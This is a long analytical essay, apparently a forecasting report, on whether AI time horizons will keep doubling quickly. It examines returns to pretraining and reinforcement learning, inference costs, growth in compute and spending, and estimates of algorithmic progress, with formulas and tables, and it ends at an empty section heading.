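GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the standard example of disappointing results from pretraining. Some observers concluded that pretraining no longer produced worthwhile gains. Others replied that OpenAI had used only about ten times as much compute as for GPT-4, rather than the hundredfold increase people associated with a new generation, and that people were comparing the model with reasoning models.

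The ECI supports the second reading. GPT-4.5 scored about ten points higher than the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, a gain of about 11 points a year. That is slower than the 14 points a year for reasoning models, but faster than the 8.3 points a year by which record scores rose before April 2024. But GPT-4.5 scored about five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. Pretraining still improved models considerably, but reasoning improved them more, probably for less money.

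Developers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), GPT-5 was probably not based on a much better pretrained model. That would suggest OpenAI expected less from further pretraining than from reinforcement learning. This is evidence of weaker returns to pretraining, but only relative to reinforcement learning. A company with a fixed budget would neglect pretraining if another method improved its models more, even if pretraining worked as well as ever.

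More recent evidence suggests that pretraining has not stalled. Claude Mythos Preview is estimated to be about five times as large as its predecessor. If that is correct, Anthropic again found a much bigger model worth its cost. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 showing how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Regular perplexity figures from several companies would test the argument about pretraining much more directly than time horizons, which mix the effects of pretraining with those of reinforcement learning.

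The best-informed outside view of the data supply comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute. According to the findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw no evidence that data, compute or algorithms would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. They are not confident in this, since their view of the limits changed several times as they learned more. Readers can't check it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Twelve months is also a short time in which to judge a plateau, since even with a ceiling of 400 hours, the doubling time would only just have reached eight months by then.

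### Cheap gains from reinforcement learning

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that developers had already increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

Suppose that pretraining costs one million units and reinforcement learning starts at one unit. Raising reinforcement learning by six factors of ten, to a million units, only doubles the total, from about one million to two million. The next tenfold increase raises the total to 11 million, five and a half times as much. If the total budget instead quadruples each year from two million and pretraining stays the same, reinforcement learning can grow sevenfold in the first year and a little over fourfold in the second, less than a factor of ten in either year.

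If each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of capability, this source of progress must slow sharply. Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning uses compute around a million times less efficiently than pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns from every fragment of text, while in reinforcement learning it may get a single right-or-wrong verdict after hours of computation. Longer tasks require more computation for each verdict.

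People who expect fast progress accept part of this argument. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. He infers that research effort produces more progress than he had thought. It could equally mean that researchers found easy gains that will run out.

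*METR Time Horizons* used the argument to forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from 3.5 months during 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. Even so, the two fast years would leave the time horizon about ten times as long as under the old trend, without compute costs growing any faster than before.

GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a weak test of this forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would reach about 33 hours in September 2026. If doubling instead slowed steadily over 2026, to once every seven months by the end of the year, it would reach about 25 hours. The reported 40 hours is closer to the projection without a slowdown, but METR's measurements are much too imprecise to distinguish 25 from 33. METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't rule out a slowdown either, because a trend line through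 many models hardly changes if only the last few fall behind.

The ECI is a better test because its record scores stay close to their trend line. That line was at 137.3 in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and at 14 points a year it reaches 165 by September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. It scored 170 on the mathematics part of the index but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the iXBT article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

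A reader of the forum post saw apparent early support for the forecast in METR's chart of 80% horizons, where progress stagnated after GPT-4, then became very fast, and seemed to return to its old slope after o3. Claude Opus 4.6 also lay on that flatter line, but the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, did not. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 with an 80% horizon of about four hours. At a seven-month doubling time, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes would have grown to only about 42 minutes by then. The 27-minute figure was probably too low, but even doubling it would give less than an hour and a half by April.

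Redwood Research expected something similar in August 2025. It noted that progress that year fitted a single jump with the release of o3, followed by a return to roughly the old pace, and it expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's horizon on TH1.1, that rate gives a horizon of about 18 hours by September 2026, less than half of what METR reports for GPT-6 Astra.

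The slowdown these forecasts predicted for 2026 is therefore not visible by November. That doesn't refute Ord's arithmetic. Reinforcement learning may have taken longer than expected to account for a large share of compute, or better methods and larger base models may have made up for its slower growth. AI's help with research could also have hidden a slowdown. Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to METR, which is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. If AI's help is offsetting diminishing returns, progress depends on that help continuing to grow.

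### Whether longer horizons are bought

Ord makes a related argument about inference, the computation a model performs while it works on a task. He argues that if most of the recent progress comes from reasoning models using more inference, the pace should soon fall back to what it was before 2024. Inference adds a cost to every task, whereas a developer pays for training only once. Ord finds that the hourly costs of some models are already close to those of people.

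METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows a limit to this explanation. METR plotted the time horizons of several models against the number of tokens (fragments of text) each could use. GPT-4o levelled off at around ten minutes, while GPT-5 got past two hours. More computation could reasonably explain GPT-5's success on ten-minute tasks, but no practical number of tokens would have let GPT-4o keep up on two-hour tasks. Training made the difference, partly by teaching GPT-5 to use a long chain of reasoning.

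A fairer test gives old and new models the same budget. METR has done this with its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first results, from a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% of extra speed, mostly on ideas that fail, and stressed that this number is very uncertain.

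Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. METR couldn't distinguish any gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. All six had the same spending limit, so higher spending can't account for the whole improvement. But METR estimates that people would have made the training about 4% faster for $10,000. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay a person for 22 hours at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour.

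Spending inside AI companies is rising fast. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Most of the increase seems to pay for more work rather than more expensive work. According to iXBT, agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before. If both figures describe a typical researcher, an agent costs about $53 an hour, well below METR's figure of $150 for a person, although many of the agent's hours go into failed attempts.

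The strongest reply to Ord is that once one model can do something at great expense, later models soon do it for much less, as Epoch AI's price data show. If the price of a capability falls by 90% a year, AI that costs three times as much as a person on a task will match the person's cost after about six months, and AI that costs ten times as much will match it after a year.

Under that assumption, cost delays the use of AI by a fixed time but doesn't change the doubling time, unless frontier tasks keep getting more expensive relative to human labor. If their relative cost doubled every year, the delay would grow by 0.3 years each year, and the longest affordable horizon would double every 5.2 months instead of every four. The relative cost would have to rise a hundredfold every year to lengthen the doubling time to 12 months. Companies will therefore probably use long-horizon AI later than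 METR's chart suggests because of its cost, but this is weak evidence for a plateau.

### Whether language models can reach general intelligence

Some of the best-known sceptics make a different claim, that the approach itself is limited. Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, considers large language models a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence. He works instead on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings change. Gary Marcus has long argued that language models generalise unreliably to situations unlike their training data, and that AI also needs explicit reasoning with symbols and rules.

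Both could be right even if the time horizon keeps doubling every four months until 2028. METR's chart covers self-contained technical tasks, and a model might learn to complete months-long tasks of this kind without understanding the physical world or coping with new situations as people do. Conversely, language models might stall next year and still become the basis of a more general system built in the 2030s.

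Their objections are relevant to the doubling time only where they predict something about it. Marcus's point about unreliable generalisation is relevant because it implies that gains will be mostly on tasks similar to those developers train for, and that time horizons will grow more slowly on tasks that are hard to check. The steady trend on WeirdML and the weak results on judgement fit that prediction. METR's tasks are similar to the work developers train for, so time horizons on them could keep growing quickly even if Marcus is right.

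### One paradigm after another

The general reply to all these arguments is that progress has continued before when a paradigm faded. When returns from larger pretraining runs were disappointing, reasoning and reinforcement learning took over, and progress sped up. Redwood Research made this argument in 2025, counting that year's gains as evidence against the idea that AI had reached the top of its S-curve soon after GPT-4.

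Ge and colleagues point out a weakness in this reply, which is that anyone who extends METR's line is in effect predicting that breakthroughs will keep arriving on time. Breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but nothing guarantees the next one, and there is only one clear example in language models of a new breakthrough taking over from an earlier one.

Even that handover was not smooth, as the best score on the ECI seems to have barely risen in the 13 months before April 2024. If a similar 13-month stall occurred during the two years from November 2026, and the horizon otherwise kept doubling every four months, the horizon would double 2.75 times instead of six, or once every 8.7 months on average. In November 2028 it would be about 270 hours rather than 2,560.

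## Can computing power keep growing fast enough?

Progress could also slow because developers run short of computing power, even if the current paradigm keeps working. A severe shortage is unlikely before 2028, since the largest companies expect to spend even more in 2027 and the biggest new data centers are already under construction. After that, computing power can keep quadrupling every year only if spending on it soon reaches a sizable share of the world economy.

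### How fast compute is growing

Since 2020, developers have used about five times as much compute each year to train frontier language models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The 90% interval that Epoch AI gives for this rate runs from four to six times. Other measures have grown more slowly:

| Quantity | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| Compute for frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5 times |
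| OpenAI's total computing capacity, 2024 and 2025 | 4 times |
| Capacity of the largest data center, since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 and 2026 | 1.8 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5 times |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) bases its estimate for OpenAI on the electrical power the company disclosed, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

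If spending grows 1.8 times a year and performance per dollar grows 1.5 times, companies get about 2.7 times as much new computing power each year, close to the growth in chip sales. Training runs have grown faster than that because the leading developers use a rising share of the world's chips and each run takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4 times a year and will reach its useful limit of about nine months around 2027. Instead of training for longer than that, a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. The limit would slow the growth of single training runs, but it wouldn't reduce a developer's total compute, because chips that finish a run sooner can be used for experiments.

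SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power of any known data center, equal to 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The largest by electrical power is the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

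According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site it expects by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100 equivalents. Growing from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months would mean doubling every 11 months, so the planned growth is slower. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, which leaves little time to build a larger one before then.

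Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), up from $413 billion in 2025 and $224 billion in 2024 (Quartz, 2026). Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google also expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald considers a total of $1 trillion likely for 2027, while Bank of America estimates $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Spending would then grow by about 40% to 60% in 2027, down from roughly 80% in each of the two previous years. If chips keep improving at the same rate, the computing power bought each year would still grow by a factor of 2 to 2.4.

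### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The models with the most training compute are not always the best. OpenAI probably used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains, although it had previously used about 100 times more with each full generation. On the old pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

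Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. The methods behind reasoning models then made later training so productive that a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on later training.

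Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, training tasks and time, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore trained a smaller model as far as it could. Its total spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A smaller final training run doesn't mean that a company is using less compute to make progress.

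Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly from a small base. Outsiders can't easily check whether that happened, because data on closed models are limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

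If the largest training run grew fivefold each year, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. Colossus 2 could perform that many in a little over three months if its chips ran at a third of their peak speed. So the hardware for such a run exists, but applying the fivefold rate to the closed models of 2026 is still an extrapolation.

### How slower compute would slow the time horizon

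Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive how slower compute growth should affect the time horizon. They start from the observation that the horizon and OpenAI's research and development compute each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. This compute includes training runs and experiments but not answering customers' requests.

They assume that the horizon H depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute C and the algorithmic gain A:

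H = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) × E^λ

E is the compute for experiments, and λ sets the benefit of additional experiments. A positive φ means ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain requires more experiments than the last.

Dividing by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^φ. When E^λ grows faster than A^φ, algorithmic progress speeds up, and when it grows more slowly, progress slows down. Growth therefore settles at the rate that keeps the ratio constant. With g for the yearly growth of a quantity's logarithm, that rate is

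g(A) = (λ/φ) × g(E)

Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

g(H) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute R, then C, E and R all grow at the same rate, and

g(H) = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × g(R)

Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too. If γ remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

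Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/φ at OpenAI. If research compute quadruples every year (two doublings), the horizon doubles 2 × 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 1.77 times a year, or once every 6.8 months, about the same as METR's original estimate.

To check whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. They inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores and also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

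A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data, but the largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same text, which left the biggest one with too little for its size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. Some flattening remained, and a version in which γ declines as compute grows fits slightly better. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

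The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, reported by The Information in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than on its trend, because it has further to go and more of its doublings fall after the slowdown. If γ declines, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

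The forecast of 2033 is already out of date because the horizon has grown faster than assumed. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach a working month by January 2028 even if it doubled only every seven months. That is about when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would mainly affect longer tasks. If compute growth halved in January 2028, the horizon would reach a working year in April 2032 instead of March 2030 on the seven-month trend, and in June 2029 instead of October 2028 on the four-month trend.

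The long delays depend on the assumption that algorithmic progress requires compute for experiments and that AI does not take over the research. In the main version of the theory, adding researchers, whether human or AI, contributes nothing to this progress. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more compute.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which research depends on staff as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6 times a year, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. But AI systems that do research could make the effective workforce grow much faster. Under the same estimates, if compute had been quadrupling every year, the workforce would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to fully offset the halving.

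### What a 12-month doubling time would take

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, the doubling time rises by the same factor by which the logarithmic growth of compute falls. Going from seven months to 12 requires compute growth to fall to 7/12, or 58%, of its former rate. Going from four months to 12 requires it to fall to a third. For a developer whose compute has been quadrupling every year, the conversion looks like this:

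| New yearly growth of compute | Share of the old rate | Doubling time, from 7 months | Doubling time, from 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 100% | 7 months | 4 months |
| 3 times | 79% | 9 months | 5 months |
| 2.5 times | 66% | 11 months | 6 months |
| 2.2 times | 57% | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1.6 times | 34% | 21 months | 12 months |

The conversion is less reliable for a four-month doubling time, because compute growth alone doesn't explain why the horizon has been doubling that fast. With the estimates of γ and λ/φ above, research compute would have to grow more than tenfold a year. OpenAI's total capacity only quadrupled. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, according to the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Even if each dollar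 bought one and a half times as much compute, Anthropic's compute for these uses would have grown only about 7.5-fold.

Something other than the amount of compute must therefore have made the time horizon grow faster since 2024, and reasoning and reinforcement learning are the obvious candidates. If their gains also depend on growing compute, the effect of a compute slowdown can still be calculated from a doubling time of four months. If the gains were partly a one-off, the doubling time could drift back towards seven months without any compute shortage, and a much smaller slowdown in compute would then be enough to lengthen it to 12 months.

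### When shortages could begin

In 2024, Epoch AI analysed whether scaling could continue to 2030 and found that electric power was the tightest limit. It judged training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations feasible by then. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4, so training compute could grow about threefold a year from mid-2025. If growth in all research compute slowed from fivefold a year to threefold, a four-month capability doubling time would become about six months, and a seven-month one about ten.

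Companies plan to add power quickly. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, a little over twice the current size of New Carlisle. Newer chips also do more computation with the same power, and developers can spread a training run over several sites. Connecting these sites to the grid could still cause delays. In June 2026, the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

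*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter of 2026, partly because other companies delivered computing capacity late. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis ranked chip production as the next limit. Production depends partly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. A serious memory shortage should slow the growth of chip sales. The computing power sold each quarter is still growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, though that is down from roughly 6 in 2023.

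For now, the leading developers can increase their computing power faster than chip production grows by taking a larger share of the chips. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute used about 6 million H100 equivalents, by the sum of Epoch AI's central estimates. About 16 million were in operation worldwide. If the five quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would need every AI chip in the world by spring 2029. Their growth would have to slow before then, unless chip production sped up.

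To sustain fourfold annual growth in computing power after that point, spending would have to grow about 2.7 times a year, even if chips improved 1.5 times a year. Annual spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $7 trillion in 2029, roughly 5% of the world's output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to dramatically accelerate the economy. If the leading developers' computing power instead grew only as fast as chip sales do now, at 2.5 times a year, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about six months.

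Money could run short sooner. In the year to September 2026, the four big technology companies had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after investment), 70% less than a year earlier. Bank of America expects it to fall to about minus $163 billion in 2027. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering $95 billion. Growth is also slowing in the advertising and retail businesses that help pay for the expansion, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day after its October results.

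AI revenue is also growing quickly, though. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But its five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing fast to pay for them. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, which makes it difficult to stop spending suddenly but leaves it exposed if demand is lower than expected.

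Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing, because companies would keep adding chips to those they already have. Suppose a developer's compute has quadrupled every year, and its yearly spending on new chips then stays flat while the chips keep improving. If it retires no old chips, its compute grows by a factor of 2.1 in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 1.6 in the fourth. A seven-month doubling time for AI capability would rise to 13 months in the first year, while a four-month one would take about four years to reach 12. If the developer halved its spending instead, its compute would grow by a factor of only 1.6 in the first year, and even a four-month doubling time would rise to about 12 months at once.

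## How much can better algorithms add?

If computing power stopped growing, better algorithms could keep AI capability rising, but at perhaps half the current pace, and progress would probably keep slowing after that. The size of the drop is very uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates vary partly because researchers count different things and have little data.

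### Measuring the compute saved

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute older and newer models need to reach the same score. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, training a model to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

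Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that estimates of how much compute better algorithms save could change about tenfold depending on whether the target score was easy or difficult. Older methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little.

For language models, the standard estimate is about three times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, derived it from 231 models published from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for how badly a model predicts text:

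L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is its size and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage every year. On that assumption, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, and only the period before reasoning models.

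The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the method attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute, and the estimate is too low. If good algorithms let developers use less compute, the estimate is too high. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

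Ho and other researchers later repeated the exercise with the capability scores behind the ECI. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI uses a simpler formula:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the capability score, F is training compute, k measures how much the score rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, and the average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

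The estimate of algorithmic progress depends almost entirely on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and an estimate of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and an estimate of 20 times a year. A lower k means that compute helps less, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to algorithms. The full range of estimates is 1 to 50 times a year.

### Catching up with an existing capability

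*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher for the AI safety institute MIRI, gives a much higher estimate, a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Scher looked at how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability. For various levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he tracked how the least compute anyone had used to reach each one fell over time. The median decline across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average using his own weights was a factor of 57.

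The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach the level with the highest rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, but nobody had invented a far better algorithm in that week. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that this spread shows the method is unreliable. When Scher left out Grok 3 and another model that used a lot of compute, the average fell to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16.

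Shah still agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catching up. He forecast that the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, while Scher forecast a 20-fold fall.

Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with only 3% of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, and DistilBERT was no more capable than that model. Forecasts of the longest time horizon depend on progress at the frontier, so Scher's rates are too high for them. The rates are more useful for predicting how soon other developers can afford a capability that only one company has today.

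### If compute stopped growing

Estimates from 2026 still disagree about the yearly gain from better algorithms. Ho's best guess in his review for Epoch AI is a factor of about 10, including gains from reinforcement learning, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6, based on a study from 2024. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured a factor of only 1.57 in experiments with small models.

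A simple calculation shows how much these differences matter. Suppose each doubling of effective compute always adds the same fraction of a doubling to the time horizon. If training compute grows five times a year and algorithms improve three times a year, effective compute grows 15 times. Without any growth in compute, it would grow only three times. The doubling time would then rise by a factor of ln 15 / ln 3, or about 2.5. The same calculation for other rates gives:

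| Algorithmic gain in a year | Source of the rate | Doubling time, from 7 months | Doubling time, from 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, small models | 32 months | 18 months |
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's interval | 23 months | 13 months |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 17 months | 10 months |
| 6 times | Epoch AI's capability scores | 13 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 12 months | 7 months |
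| 50 times | High end of Ho's interval | 10 months | 6 months |

The faster algorithms improve, the less of past progress came from compute, and the less its absence would hurt.

The *Rosetta Stone* study allows a rough check of the six-times row. It estimates that frontier models gained 0.55 capability units a year and that algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. By the study's conversion from capability to time horizon, 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 4 months, and 0.3 units to about 7.5 months. This estimate is also very uncertain. Algorithms alone could have added anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which corresponds to doubling times from 23 months down to 4.5 months.

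A complete halt in compute growth is an extreme case. If growth instead slowed from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, compute would double half as often. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a capability doubling time of seven months would then lengthen to ten months, and one of four months to just under six.

### Experiments need compute too

The table is optimistic because it assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate without more compute. But developers need compute to test their ideas. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute would therefore lengthen the doubling times to 14 and 8 months, instead of 10 and just under 6.

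If compute stopped growing altogether, algorithmic progress would continue but keep slowing. Suppose that with a fixed amount of compute for experiments, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. Starting from three times a year, the result is:

| Time since compute stopped growing | Yearly rate of algorithmic gain | Doubling time, from 7 months | Doubling time, from 4 months |
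|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 1 year | 1.7 times | 36 months | 21 months |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 55 months | 32 months |

The assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find is only illustrative. According to Ho's review, estimates of the returns to AI software research are very uncertain, with some above the assumed value and others below it. AI systems that design better experiments could also get more out of the same chips.

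Developers can't get around limited compute simply by running smaller experiments. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the largest had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Some ideas that work well in small models fail in large ones, and others look unimpressive until they are tried at scale.

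### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from the growth of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gains of 2012 to 2023 by training small models with and without the main improvements of that period. They compared these models with an LSTM, the kind of network developers used for language before the Transformer, the design behind today's models. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, while Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 for the whole period.

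Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less for a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 2023 levels of compute and estimated an efficiency gain of 352 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more in large models, added a factor of 3.7. The other improvements they counted added only a factor of 2.6 over the whole period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts that factor of 2.6 to about 9% a year.

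*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how this misleads the usual method. Suppose a new design saves ten times more compute at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. The usual method would report a tenfold gain from algorithms over those seven years, or almost 40% a year, even if nobody had improved the design in that time.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right and nothing else improves, a halt in compute growth would bring AI capability close to a plateau. The total gain they estimate averages about 2.1 times a year. If only the 9% remained, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about nine years.

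This is probably far too pessimistic. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation to 2023 spans about a 100,000-fold increase in compute. The experiments also leave out better data, reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. Ho notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and gains from scale can't easily explain that improvement.

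*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If their compute were fixed, they might look for different improvements and find more than the past record suggests.

Published methods may also understate what the best developers can do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most frontier progress to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold in its data. Algorithmic improvements shared across developers added only a factor of 7.5, but methods specific to individual developers made the compute needed for the same capability differ by a factor of up to 61.

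### Better data and more practice

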